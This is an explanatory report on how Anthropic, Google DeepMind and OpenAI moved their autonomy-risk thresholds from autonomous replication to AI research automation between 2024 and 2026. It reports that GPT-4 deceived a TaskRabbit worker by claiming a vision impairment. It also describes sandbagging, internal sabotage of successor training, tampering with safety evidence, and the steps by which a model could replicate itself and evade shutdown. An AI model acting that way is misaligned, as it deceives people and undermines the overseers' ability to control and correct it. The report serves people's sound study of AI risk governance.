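# From Autonomous Replication to AI Research Automation: How AI Developers Redefined Autonomy Risk

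## What safety frameworks are and what they meant by autonomy risk

Between October 2024 and April 2025, the AI developers Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI changed the main ability they use to judge whether an AI system could become dangerous by acting on its own. Until then, they had tested for autonomous replication, a model's ability to acquire money and computers and run copies of itself, and some had promised stronger safeguards if a model could do this. Each company dropped or demoted that test and made the ability to automate AI research its main threshold for autonomy risk.

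Developers redefined autonomy risk in their safety frameworks, the policies they publish to link dangerous abilities in their models to the protections those abilities call for. The idea comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and was still called ARC Evals in 2023. In the basic scheme, set out in METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), a developer states in advance what level of ability it can handle safely with its current protections, and under what conditions going further would be too dangerous. Anthropic (2023) published the first such policy that September. By December 2025 twelve companies had one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The dangers these policies covered most often were biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research, while only some covered autonomous replication. The frameworks began as voluntary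 promises, but lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since built on them, as the research organisation GovAI notes in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

### From threat model to safeguard

A safety framework starts from a threat model, a step-by-step account of how a model could lead to severe harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The developer works backwards from the threat model to a capability threshold, the level of ability at which the harm becomes realistic enough to call for stronger safeguards. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) describes Google DeepMind's version of this step as finding the minimal abilities a model would need to play a role in the harm. Evaluations then test whether a model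 is near the threshold, and safeguards are the protections the developer must have in place if it is.

Suppose a developer worries about the electricity grid. In its threat model, someone with little technical training uses the model to break into a utility's control computers, and a region loses power for weeks in January. The developer therefore sets its threshold as the ability to guide a novice through the whole break-in at a well-defended utility. It can't test this on a real utility, so it builds twenty practice networks and decides beforehand that a model may have reached the threshold if it gets into at least ten. A new model gets into thirteen, which is above that cutoff.

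The developer can accept the result and delay the release until it has trained the model to refuse such requests, set up monitoring for users who get around the refusals, and secured the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run). If it suspects that the practice networks were too easy, it can instead pay for a slower, more realistic test before deciding.

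Under its 2023 policy, Anthropic would pause training when a model triggered a test, then work out whether the test had been too cautious. If so, it would write new tests and amend the policy before resuming training. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results of automated tests. It can conclude that the model has crossed the threshold, conclude that it has not, or ask for a "deep dive" with outside experts. OpenAI's leaders make the final decision.

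When a model trips a test, building a better one is often sensible, because the alternative is an expensive precaution against a risk that may not exist. But METR (2024) recognized early on that a developer under commercial pressure could also design the new test to get the answer it wants. Something mildly similar happened with Anthropic's autonomy evaluation. In October 2024, the company disclosed in its log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026) that it had replaced the evaluation's placeholder tasks, although on one reading its own rules required it to amend the policy as well. Anthropic thought the new tasks were a stronger test, and they may have been, but outsiders had to take that largely on trust.

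A model gains ability during training, so a developer that tests too rarely can train it past a threshold without noticing. Anthropic planned to test after every fourfold increase in "effective compute" (training computation adjusted for better algorithms, a rough measure of progress). It also planned a safety margin of about sixfold, so that its tests would trigger before a model reached the threshold. A year later, Anthropic conceded that its evaluations in one domain had no such margin by design, because its techniques could not yet predict the margin with confidence.

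### Agents, and why developers test what a model could do

A language model on its own only produces text. It becomes an agent when engineers wrap it in software, usually called a scaffold, that lets it use a computer. The scaffold gives the model a task and a set of tools, such as a web browser or a command line. The model writes a command, the scaffold runs it and returns the output, and the model uses that output to write the next command. This repeats until the model marks the task as finished or the budget runs out. For its 2023 autonomy tests, Anthropic planned to give the model a command line on an internet-connected machine and about $1,000 of computation per attempt, roughly the cost of eight hours of an expert's time.

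The same model can do much more with a better scaffold, better prompts or some extra training. Testers therefore try to draw out the most a model can do, which they call elicitation. OpenAI treats the result of a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on the model's abilities.

Safety frameworks focus on capability, meaning what a model could do if it tried, rather than propensity, meaning what it tends to do. A commercial model asked to steal passwords will probably refuse, but that refusal reflects its training and reveals very little about whether it knows how. Anthropic wrote its 2023 threshold to ignore refusals, reasoning that someone who stole the weights could almost certainly train the refusals away for less than 1% of what the model had cost to make. OpenAI runs its tests on versions of a model that rarely refuse.

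Another reason to prefer capability is that propensity is hard to establish by sampling. A model that has never tried to copy itself in ten thousand test runs might do so in the next one, or only when it detects that it isn't being tested. If a developer can establish that a model is unable to copy itself, the developer doesn't need to establish whether it would try.

It is getting harder to show that a model lacks a capability. A model might underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging and which OpenAI listed in 2025 as an area for further research. Models also keep gaining capabilities they lacked before. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic expects that the case for trusting a model may at first rely heavily on what the model cannot do, and will later also need monitoring and evidence about its propensities, or what it tends to do. The developer xAI bases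 its limit for loss-of-control risk directly on propensity. The limit, which METR reproduces, is undemanding, since it says only that a model should lie less than half the time on a benchmark that pressures it to be dishonest.

### Three meanings of autonomy

In 2023, developers used "autonomy" for at least three abilities a model might have: working alone on long tasks, surviving and copying itself outside its developer's control, and improving AI, either itself or its successors.

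The clearest example of this confusion is OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), whose single "Model autonomy" category mixes the three across four risk levels. A model reached "medium" if it could chain actions together and acquire resources, for instance by renting a server or completing a freelance job, or if it could handle well-specified coding tasks. It reached "high" if it could do open-ended machine-learning work on a production codebase, of a kind that would be a significant step towards self-improvement. It reached "critical" if it could survive profitably and replicate "in the wild" with minimal instruction, get its own weights out past prevailing security, or carry out AI research entirely by itself, such as finding and validating a way to double the efficiency of computation. Readers therefore could not tell from a "critical" rating alone whether a model was likely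 to escape or to invent its own successor.

OpenAI grouped escape, resource acquisition and self-improvement together because it regarded autonomy as a prerequisite for all three. This caused few problems while models fell well short of all of them, but a model can have some of these abilities without the others. A model might work unattended for days on a company's software and still be unable to get past an identity check to open a bank account. A crude program that spreads a model from one unprotected machine to the next doesn't need any research ability. And a model that speeds up AI research has no need to escape, because it does that work best in its developer's data centre, with its developer's approval.

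Others distinguished replication from AI research from the beginning. In 2023, METR, which did most to develop replication testing, already considered the automation of AI research a graver danger than replication. It thought a model capable of replication would require very strong information security. It placed research automation, along with the potential for human extinction, among abilities that would need protections "very far from what can be achieved today" and might justify an indefinite pause. Anthropic's first policy made early signs of replication the trigger for its next safety level and listed AI research separately in its speculations about the level after that. Google DeepMind gave autonomy and machine-learning research separate domains in May 2024.

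OpenAI followed in April 2025, when it split its old category into "AI Self-improvement", "Long-range Autonomy" and "Autonomous Replication and Adaptation". Only AI Self-improvement kept its own thresholds. Microsoft still combines two of the senses of autonomy in one category. Under its framework, as quoted by METR, a model reaches "high" on "Advanced Autonomy" if it can do several days' worth of general work alone, and "critical" if it can automate the whole process of AI research and development.

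### Misuse, misalignment and loss of control

These abilities can lead to harm in two ways, which call for different protections. One is misuse, in which a person directs the model to cause harm. The other is misalignment, in which the model has goals that conflict with what its developers, its users or society intended, and causes the harm itself.

People worry about loss of control because of misalignment. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted by METR, defines loss of control as the risk of humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* defines it similarly but also includes autonomous conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. According to a summary by the security association ASIS International, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare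 and Prunkl, 2026) found experts widely split on how likely loss of control is, with some calling it implausible and others thinking it likely enough to worry about.

Replication could result from human misuse or from a model acting on its own. METR imagined terrorists or rogue states releasing self-spreading AI agents that grow to millions of copies, but it also allowed that the model might steal its own weights. Google DeepMind focused more on misuse. Dragan and colleagues say the company's main aim on autonomy was to assess what "threat actors" could do with a capable model. Anthropic, by contrast, described autonomy and replication as a danger "even if no one deliberately intends to misuse them", though its planned security measures were mostly meant to stop thieves. It judged that a model just over its threshold could probably not survive in the real world or get past even simple security,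 and that theft of the model was the larger risk.

The safeguards a developer needs depend on whether the threat is a malicious user or a misaligned model. Against a malicious user, the developer can train the model to refuse harmful requests, monitor for abuse, and limit access to trusted people. These measures do little about a misaligned model working inside the company, where there is no user account to close. There the developer has to restrict what the model can access, oversee its actions, or show that it lacks the ability or the inclination to do harm. So a developer that concludes replication adds little to the threat from criminals has not yet addressed the risk of a misaligned model copying itself.

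Loss of control does not have to involve copying either. One threshold in Anthropic's 2026 policy concerns AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets. Anthropic's near-term worry is that a model inside an AI company could do lasting damage without leaving the company's systems, by manipulating how its successors are trained or tampering with the evidence people use to judge whether those successors are safe.

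### Threat models and proxies

In the grid example, the developer fears a blackout but tests whether the model can break into practice networks, because this is easier to measure and the model's score should rise with the danger. This kind of measure is a proxy. OpenAI uses the word for its automated tests, and Anthropic described its autonomy tasks in 2023 as "simpler precursors" to replication in the real world.

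A proxy can overstate or understate risk. A model might get into thirteen practice networks but fail against a real utility, where defenders notice and respond, and the developer would have delayed a release unnecessarily. Another might do badly on the practice networks and still cause a blackout in a way the developer never thought to test, such as by persuading an employee to hand over a password. A proxy can also become less informative over time. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for research automation, but admitted that confidently ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like.

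A whole threshold, and not just a test, can serve as a proxy, and this matters most for the dispute over autonomy. A developer might single out research automation because its threat model is that AI progress speeds up until human oversight can't keep pace. Or it might use research automation as a proxy, because a model good enough to do AI research is probably good at most other things, including replication, and research is easier to test. Anthropic gives reasons of both kinds for concentrating on AI research within a broader threshold that also covers energy, robotics and weapons development. It argues that faster AI research could bring on the other threats very quickly, and that AI research is also "more tractable to assess".

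The two reasons are open to different objections. A critic who disputes the threat model has to show that faster AI research is less dangerous than it looks, or that oversight could keep up. A critic can challenge the proxy simply by describing a model that is mediocre at research but very good at fraud, intrusion and staying hidden, and asking which of the developer's remaining tests would detect it.

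## Autonomous replication and the tasks built to test for it

An AI system is capable of autonomous replication if, without a person's help, it can get money and computers, run copies of itself on those computers, and keep the copies running. ARC Evals, the project of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) that later became METR, described this on an early version of its website as the ability to "survive on a cloud server, obtain money and compute resources" and use them to make more copies. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato et al., 2023) added the ability to cope with new obstacles and called the combined abilities "autonomous replication and adaptation", or ARA. Google DeepMind's researchers call much the same thing self-proliferation.

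### What a model would have to do

To replicate, a model would first need an income, perhaps from freelance coding jobs or fraud. It would then have to rent computers by opening an account with a cloud company, paying in a way the company accepts, and getting past the checks meant to keep out bots and criminals.

The model would also need a copy of its own weights. A commercial model's weights are stored on its developer's servers, so an outside thief or the model itself would have to steal them. This step is trivial with an open-weight model, because the developer has put the weights online for anyone to download. Kinniment and colleagues left escape from the developer out of their definition, so a model could be capable of replication even if it couldn't get past its developer's security. The ability would start to matter if the weights got out some other way. The model would then have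 to install the weights on a machine with enough memory and connect them to a scaffold, so that the new copy could act as well as produce text.

Each copy has to earn enough to rent the server it runs on. Suppose a server that can run the model rents for $3 an hour, or about $2,200 a month. A copy that earns $1,500 a month will use up its savings and stop. A copy that earns $5,000 a month can pay for itself and a second copy, and if the second earns as much, the pair can pay for two more. This growth would continue until the paid work ran out or somebody intervened.

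Adaptation belongs in the definition because somebody would probably intervene. A cloud company might close the account after a fraud complaint, or a bank might freeze the money. The model would have to detect the problem, find another host, and move before it lost access to the old one.

A model that is fairly good at each of these stages could still fail to complete all of them. If there are five stages and any failure ends the attempt, a model that passes each stage 80% of the time will complete the sequence about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). At 50% per stage, it will succeed about 3% of the time. But a model that can easily make a thousand attempts may need only one success to get started.

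Computer worms have copied themselves from machine to machine for decades, but a worm does only what its author programmed. It usually relies on a particular security flaw, and once administrators fix that flaw, the worm can't devise another way in. It also runs on other people's computers without permission, so it doesn't need money to pay for computing time.

A person who downloads an open-weight model and runs it on a rented server also makes a new copy. People do this every day, and it is no evidence of the model's abilities, because the person supplies the money, the account and the know-how.

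In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), researchers at Fudan University instructed agents running on two open-weight models to replicate themselves. The agents never refused, and they succeeded in most trials. In three of its ten trials, the agent running on Meta's Llama 3.1 failed to work out how to replicate, in one case because it overlooked that a copied model does nothing until someone starts it. The experiment tested installation, which is a real part of replication, but the agents did not have to earn money, rent a computer or deal with anyone trying to stop them.

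### ARC's test of GPT-4

Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it gave ARC early access to several versions of the model. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), ARC placed GPT-4 in a simple program that let it run code, reason step by step and delegate work to copies of itself. ARC then investigated whether the program could make more money, set up copies of itself and become more robust when running on a cloud server with a small amount of money and an account for a language-model API, which lets software send text to a model and get a reply.

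In this set-up, a "copy" was another instance of the program that sent its requests to the same company's servers, not a copy of the model's weights. The company could have stopped every copy by closing the account. ARC separately tested the installation step by having GPT-4 set up an open-source language model on a new server. Its other tasks included phishing a particular person (tricking them into giving up private information), making sensible high-level plans, hiding the model's traces on a server, and hiring people online for small jobs.

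In such a test, according to ARC Evals' website, the model proposed an action and a researcher decided whether it was safe and legal. If so, the researcher ran it and sent back the result. If the action could harm someone, the researcher made up a realistic result instead. For example, when the model wrote an email, a member of the team received it and replied according to the experiment's instructions. When the model got stuck, the researchers also made small changes to its prompts to see whether it could continue.

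In a preliminary assessment, ARC found GPT-4 "ineffective" at replicating, acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. ARC couldn't fine-tune the model (train it further) for these tasks, and it never tested the version that OpenAI released, which could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems. Both improvements were relevant to weaknesses that had limited the earlier versions. OpenAI acknowledged that ARC would need to fine-tune and test the final model to reach a reliable judgement.

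In a famous episode from this work, GPT-4 tried to get a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. It messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. ARC had prompted GPT-4 to reason out loud, and it wrote that it should hide that it was a robot and make up an excuse. It told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

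News reports presented this as an AI spontaneously hiring a human. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) corrected the story using ARC's fuller write-up. ARC's researchers had supplied the TaskRabbit account and explicitly suggested hiring someone. GPT-4 couldn't browse the web, so a researcher clicked the links, typed the text, and nudged the model's reasoning when it stalled. The lie, however, was the model's own choice. Dharna and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 was "fully capable of getting humans to do things for it", which seems too strong for one short exchange that the experimenters had largely arranged. The exchange does show that GPT-4 could invent a plausible lie when the truth would have hindered it.

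### METR's twelve tasks

In December 2023, METR published a more systematic study by Kinniment and colleagues. They built four agents, three based on versions of GPT-4 and one on Anthropic's Claude, and ran each one once on twelve tasks. The tasks ranged from looking up information on Wikipedia to carrying out a targeted phishing attack. The best agent completed four tasks. The agents generally finished only the easiest tasks, although they made some progress on the harder ones.

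In the study, an agent running on the released version of GPT-4 completed three more tasks than one running on an earlier version, so ordinary development work at OpenAI had raised the score noticeably. The quality of the scaffold and prompts also made a large difference, and the researchers saw many ways to improve theirs. Both findings suggest that the scores applied only to the particular agents tested, and that a somewhat better model or more work on the scaffold and prompts could have raised them.

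The study also ran each agent only once on each task, so it could not distinguish a task that an agent always fails from one it fails nine times in ten. This difference matters for replication because a model that fails can often try again. In *Reproducing ARC Evals’ recent report on language model agents*, an outside researcher wrote a separate agent, ran the same tasks and reproduced the results, which is some reassurance. But this agent was also simple, so the agreement is little evidence of what a large, well-funded effort could have got the same models to do.

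### One task from instruction to score

Several of these tests required the agent to install a language model on a new server. The task was on ARC's list in early 2023. Kinniment and colleagues made it one of their twelve tasks, using GPT-J, a small open-source model, and OpenAI used a version of it to test GPT-4o in 2024. The public model stood in for the agent's own weights, because an agent that can't get another model running on a server probably can't get itself running on one.

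In the version described in its *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), OpenAI gave the agent access to an account on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. It told the agent to load an open-source language model there so that other programs could send the model text over the web and receive its replies. The agent had to set up a machine, log in, install the model and connect it to a web server that would pass requests to it. Because OpenAI provided the account and the model was open-source, the agent didn't have to find money, open an account or obtain secret weights.

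In most runs, GPT-4o managed individual steps, such as creating the digital key for logging in to the machine, or logging in. It then often spent a long time on trial-and-error debugging of simple mistakes, such as misusing software or inventing features that did not exist. A few runs passed OpenAI's automated grader, but human reviewers found that the agent had not done what it was asked. In one, it had started a web server that accepted requests in the right format, but no language model was producing the replies. OpenAI counted such runs as failures and gave GPT-4o a score of 0% across 100 trials of its replication tasks. Every version of its later o1 model that it tested also failed both of the main replication tasks, according to *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025).

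The steps that GPT-4o did complete appear only in OpenAI's written description and did not count towards the score. Kinniment and colleagues allowed partial credit, and awarded some on the GPT-J task. All-or-nothing scoring is better for testing whether a model can do the task, but it is a bad way to measure how close the model is. An agent that gets nine steps out of ten right scores the same as one that never logs in, so a small improvement could take the score from 0% to 60% without warning.

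Partial credit, by contrast, can overstate how close an agent is to replicating itself. Creating a login key is routine work that a short script could do, and an agent can collect many such points without getting any nearer to a working copy. Testers tried to get the benefits of both methods. *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (Phuong et al., Google DeepMind, 2024) divided its self-proliferation tasks into milestones to measure how far an agent got as well as whether it finished. OpenAI gave GPT-4o some simplified tasks that included hints or covered only one part of the problem.

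The same system card shows how poorly success on single skills can predict success on a longer task. Given 100 attempts at each problem, GPT-4o solved 95% of the coding questions from OpenAI's research interviews at least once. It clearly had enough programming knowledge, but it could not carry out a long series of actions and recover when one of them went wrong.

METR also tested GPT-4o on a larger, more general set of 86 tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity, research and computer use. It compared the GPT-4o agent with people working under different time limits and found no significant increase in ability over GPT-4. METR had designed the tasks to cover skills that a model would need either to replicate or to speed up AI research. A higher score would therefore have been a warning about both abilities, but would not have shown which one a model was closer to having.

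### The first thresholds

Anthropic gave its replication test the most direct role. Its first policy, from September 2023, sorted models into AI safety levels (ASLs), modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Claude 2, its best model at the time, was at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it could substantially help someone cause a catastrophe, or if it scored 50% overall on a set of replication tasks. The tasks were meant to measure abilities such as accumulating resources (for instance, through fraud) and navigating computer systems.

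If a model reached that score, Anthropic would have to protect the weights well enough that criminals and other non-state attackers were unlikely to steal them, and that a state could do so only at significant expense. It also promised not to deploy an ASL-3 model until experts had searched thoroughly for catastrophic risks in it and found none. If its protections weren't ready, it would pause training.

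An overall pass mark of 50% is an odd fit for an ability that depends on a chain of steps. A model could reach it by always passing the coding tasks and always failing the fraud tasks, but it would get stuck because it couldn't earn money. Anthropic would have treated that model the same as one that passed every task half the time, which might get through the whole chain with enough attempts. The mark is easier to defend as an early warning, which is how Anthropic presented it. Its threshold was "early signs" of the ability, in a laboratory where nobody was trying to stop the model. In the model card for Claude 3, released in March 2024, Anthropic reported that the model had made some partial progress but was below the mark, and it kept Claude 3 at ASL-2. The threshold lasted until that October, when Anthropic replaced its policy.

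OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, rated a model as "medium" for autonomy if it could acquire resources, and as "critical" if it could survive "profitably" and replicate. OpenAI was willing to release medium models, but it would not develop a critical model further unless safeguards lowered the rating. It reasoned that such a model would be very difficult to control and might adapt to attempts to shut it down.

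The level in between, "high", covered machine-learning work and had no replication test of its own. So a model that could pay for a server, install itself and run for a month before it ran out of money might still have been rated "medium" if it wasn't also good at machine learning. The framework would then have allowed OpenAI to release it. GPT-4o was far less capable than this, and OpenAI rated it "low" for autonomy.

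Google DeepMind set its threshold, "Autonomy level 1", in its *Frontier Safety Framework* of May 2024. A model would reach this level if it was "capable of expanding its effective capacity in the world by autonomously acquiring resources" and could use those resources to run and sustain more copies of itself "on hardware it rents". The company reasoned that a lack of resources normally limits how much harm someone can do, and that a model able to pay for its own growth would remove this limit. Its concern was misuse, and it listed protection against misaligned AI among the subjects that future versions might cover.

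Reaching the threshold did not trigger any particular safeguard. If a model passed the early-warning tests, Google would write a response plan, choosing from several levels of security and several levels of restriction on use. If suitable protections weren't ready, it would pause deployment or development, or add further measures such as more precise tests. Because the definition referred to rented hardware, it was narrower than ARC's and excluded a model that broke into other people's computers and ran there. Later experiments, including those in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), involved this kind of replication.

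### What the tests could and could not establish

ARC Evals hoped that "this AI model can't autonomously replicate" could serve as a simple safety argument that other people could check. The tasks were much easier than real replication, so a clear failure was useful evidence. If a model can't install a language model even when given a working cloud account, it is very unlikely to support itself in secret, whatever its goals.

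This argument depends on the testers having drawn out the model's best performance. ARC and METR both reported using simple agents and doing no fine-tuning. Some failures also had little to do with the model's underlying ability. For example, GPT-4 needed a person to operate its web browser, and a later product could supply the missing tool without the model becoming more capable.

Kinniment and colleagues thought it highly unlikely that casual users without access to fine-tuning could get the versions of GPT-4 or Claude they tested close to replication. But they did not think the results gave good assurance about the next generation of models unless developers also ran tests during training. They added that further training could produce much more competent agents even if nobody was aiming at replication. A developer could therefore rely for a while on a model's failure on these tasks as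 evidence about that model, but not about its successor.

If a model had passed one of these batteries, the result would have been harder to interpret, partly because some services were simulated. Having a researcher play the victim of a phishing email could make the task too easy, since the researcher answers from instructions and a real target might ignore the message or report it to the police. It could also make the task too hard, since the model has only one target, while a real criminal sends thousands of emails and needs only a few replies.

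The early test batteries omitted some steps of autonomous replication. Testers supplied the money and accounts, and they used public models in place of secret weights. A model could do well under these conditions and still fail outside them, for example when a bank required a passport. Because the parts were run as separate tasks, the tests also didn't show whether a model could carry on from one to the next as small errors built up. None of the early batteries required a copy to earn the money for its own servers for months while cloud companies and the police tried to find it.

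Human help also made results harder to interpret, as the TaskRabbit episode shows. If a researcher suggests the plan and clicks the links, it is hard to tell how much the model would have managed alone. Researchers have good reason to step in, such as to keep an experimental agent from defrauding real people, but each intervention makes a pass weaker evidence that the model could act without help.

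In ARC Evals' view, if a model passed the tasks, its developer would lose its simplest argument for safety, but the pass would not prove that the model was dangerous. The developer might still argue that its security was strong enough to keep the weights from being stolen, or that the model reliably did what people intended.

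## How Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI changed their thresholds

Between October 2024 and April 2025, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each removed autonomous replication from the capability thresholds in their safety frameworks. Anthropic turned its replication threshold into a checkpoint because it had concluded that the ability, at the level it had been testing for, was not dangerous enough to remain a threshold. Google DeepMind deleted its threshold because it thought other parts of its framework covered most of the danger. OpenAI moved replication to a list of topics for further research because it thought it did not yet understand the danger well enough to set a threshold.

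| Company and date of change | Old trigger | New status of replication | What a positive result now requires | Stated reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, 15 October 2024 | A score of 50% on a set of replication tasks | A checkpoint based on software tasks that take an expert 2–8 hours; absent from the policy since February 2026 | Nothing specific (while the checkpoint lasted: more testing and faster preparation of safeguards) | At the levels first considered, the ability would not call for ASL-3 safeguards |
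| Google DeepMind, 4 February 2025 | The ability to acquire resources and use them to sustain copies on rented hardware | No threshold | Nothing specific | Misalignment provisions cover most of the risk, and misuse calls for only modest security |
| OpenAI, 15 April 2025 | Surviving profitably and replicating with minimal instruction, one of several routes to a "critical" rating | A "Research Category" | Possible promotion to a tracked category, which would then need its own thresholds | The threat model is not yet mature |

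### Anthropic's checkpoint

In October 2024, Anthropic replaced its 50% mark on the replication tasks with a "Model Autonomy checkpoint". A model would reach the checkpoint if it could independently do "a wide range of advanced software engineering tasks" that would take a human expert two to eight hours each. One such task might be to find out why a payment system occasionally charges customers twice and fix the fault without breaking anything else.

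The new tasks overlapped only partly with the old ones, since a model can be very good at repairing payment systems without being good at defrauding their users. Anthropic chose software engineering tasks because it considered them possible precursors to both replication and research automation.

Reaching the checkpoint also had milder consequences than reaching the old threshold. Anthropic wrote that by then it would "aim to have met (or be close to meeting)" the ASL-3 standard for security, but it did not promise to pause if it missed this aim. The response no longer included the other half of ASL-3, which guards against misuse of a model after release. Anthropic did promise to publish an update on its progress, describe the safeguards for research automation in more detail, start testing for the full research threshold, and update its list of thresholds "to consider additional risks that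 may arise".

Anthropic explained the change in a log at the end of the policy. It wrote that it had made replication a trigger in 2023 to have "some threshold while we developed a better sense of potential threats". It now believed that replication abilities "at the levels we initially considered" would not make ASL-3 necessary.

The wording about levels leaves much unspecified. Anthropic had set its 2023 threshold low to serve as an early warning. A model that only just reached it could still be far from able to survive outside the laboratory, so the company understandably came to think the threshold too cautious. But it remained concerned about the full ability. In the same policy, it described future systems that would earn their own revenue and run copies of themselves in "large-scale, hard-to-shut-down operations", and it presented the checkpoint as a step towards managing them.

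In October 2024, Anthropic removed its low replication threshold and did not define a higher one. A model could then have progressed from early signs of replication to the full ability without crossing a replication threshold. It would probably have passed the software checkpoint on the way, but that would have led to more testing, and the only thresholds beyond it concerned weapons and AI research.

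Anthropic's policy included a list of abilities that might need stronger safeguards but for which the company could not yet say where the threshold should be. The only entry was cyberattacks. Anthropic also discussed persuasion in a footnote, explaining that it understood the subject too poorly to make commitments about it. It did not put replication on the list or discuss it in a similar footnote.

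A more general rule might still have covered replication. Before clearing a model that needed full testing, Anthropic had to make "a compelling case" that it was not overlooking any threat model that posed substantial risk. An employee worried about replication could have raised it then. But Anthropic judged its own case, and the rule, unlike the earlier 50% mark, specified no test result that would decide the question.

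Throughout the policy, Anthropic stopped specifying tests in advance and instead required its staff to argue that a model was far enough below each threshold. It reasoned that tests chosen beforehand could miss new risks or be stricter than the danger warranted, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. This change removed the replication battery, although the judgement about ASL-3 would have ended its use as a trigger anyway.

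Research automation became the policy's new autonomy threshold. Anthropic argued that AI able to significantly advance AI development could bring unpredictable gains faster than the company could evaluate them. A model that crossed the new threshold would require at least ASL-3 security, and Anthropic expected it to need stronger protection. The company would also have to argue that it had addressed the risk of the model pursuing misaligned goals.

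In *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), Anthropic named two key thresholds, the new one for research automation and one for weapons of mass destruction, but did not mention replication or its demotion. The policy does not contain the analysis behind the judgement that replication did not need ASL-3. Anthropic attributed its overall choice of priorities to commissioned research, internal discussion, and conversations with experts, forecasters and other companies.

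### What happened to the checkpoint

The checkpoint lasted sixteen months, but Anthropic had weakened the promises attached to it by May 2025, well before the end. Anthropic no longer promised to update its list of thresholds when a model reached the checkpoint, and wrote elsewhere in the policy only that it "may identify additional thresholds" as its understanding improved. It still aimed to have ASL-3 security by the time a model reached the checkpoint, and still promised a progress update and tests for the full research thresholds "and any additional risks".

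Anthropic had also dropped its promise to describe the research safeguards in more detail, but for a better reason. It had already kept the promise in March 2025, when it divided its research threshold into two levels and set out the safeguards for each.

In the same March update, Anthropic committed to reconsidering its entire list of thresholds whenever it moved to a stronger set of safeguards. This is broader than the old promise in one respect, because it applies to upgrades of every kind. If a model became dangerous enough in biology to need ASL-3, Anthropic would have to review autonomy too. But if a model reached the autonomy checkpoint without prompting an upgrade, the policy would no longer require a review of the list. Anthropic's changelog includes the new commitment but not the rewording of the checkpoint.

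The checkpoint also served as a shortcut. If a model couldn't complete software tasks of two to eight hours, Anthropic would accept this as sufficient evidence that it was below the research threshold, and would not have to test for the threshold itself. The shortcut works only while models fail the tasks, and it seems to have been of little use by February 2026, when Anthropic was judging Claude Opus 4.6 against the research threshold directly.

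Later that month Anthropic rewrote its entire policy and removed the checkpoint. It did not mention the checkpoint or replication in its two-sentence log entry for the rewrite, though one of the sentences pointed to a fuller explanation elsewhere.

The rewritten policy added a threshold for sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily, a risk that does not require the model to leave the systems it runs on. Anthropic had promised in October 2024 to consider additional risks. By May 2025 it was moving in this direction, writing that the threats from a model at its lower research threshold mostly involved "autonomous internal sabotage" and generally did not depend on anyone stealing the weights.

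### Google DeepMind's footnote

Google DeepMind's framework had included thresholds for research automation from the start. In February 2025, the company revised them and removed the separate Autonomy domain, which had contained the replication threshold. Its explanation is in footnote 9 of the new version.

Google explained in that footnote that "most of the advanced risk" captured by the old threshold now came under a new section on misaligned models. Its threat models also suggested that the risk of people deliberately misusing a model's ability to replicate would not require extra restrictions on release, and that security at about "RAND SL 2" would be adequate. RAND, an American research organisation, defines five levels of security for model weights, of which SL 2 is the second lowest. Google recommended level 4 for a model that could fully automate AI research.

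The footnote reversed Google DeepMind's earlier emphasis on misuse. The company now thought misuse of this ability warranted little action, and it attributed most of the remaining danger to misalignment, which it had left to future versions of its framework nine months earlier.

Modest security needs alone do not explain the deletion. Google recommended the same security level, level 2, for a model that could help someone cause mass casualties with a biological weapon and for both of its cyberattack thresholds, and it kept all of those. The thresholds differed in what they required before release. For weapons and cyberattacks, the company would have to develop safeguards against misuse and show that they worked before making a model generally available. It saw no need for this for replication. The replication threshold would therefore have changed very little about how Google DeepMind handled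 a model, since it required no new restrictions on users and no more security than several other thresholds already did.

Google therefore relied heavily on the misalignment section, which it described as exploratory. The section's thresholds concerned whether a model could understand its own situation and get around basic oversight well enough to undermine human control, not whether it could earn money, rent a server or keep a copy running. Google wrote that the section covered "most" of the advanced risk, but it did not identify the rest.

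### OpenAI's research categories

In April 2025, OpenAI split up its "Model autonomy" category and sorted its frontier risks into two groups. For "Tracked Categories", it sets thresholds, tests each major model and prepares safeguards. "Research Categories" are areas where it thinks severe harm is possible but is not ready to take those steps. OpenAI put AI self-improvement in the first group, along with cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and put replication and long-range autonomy in the second.

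To be tracked, a capability has to create a risk that meets five criteria:

- **Plausible:** OpenAI can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt tests whose results closely follow the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** a plausible threat model reaches OpenAI's bar for severe harm.
- **Net new:** people could not already bring about the same outcome, at the same scale and cost, with the tools of about 2021.
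- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** the harm either arrives at once or becomes inevitable because there is no feasible way to put it right.

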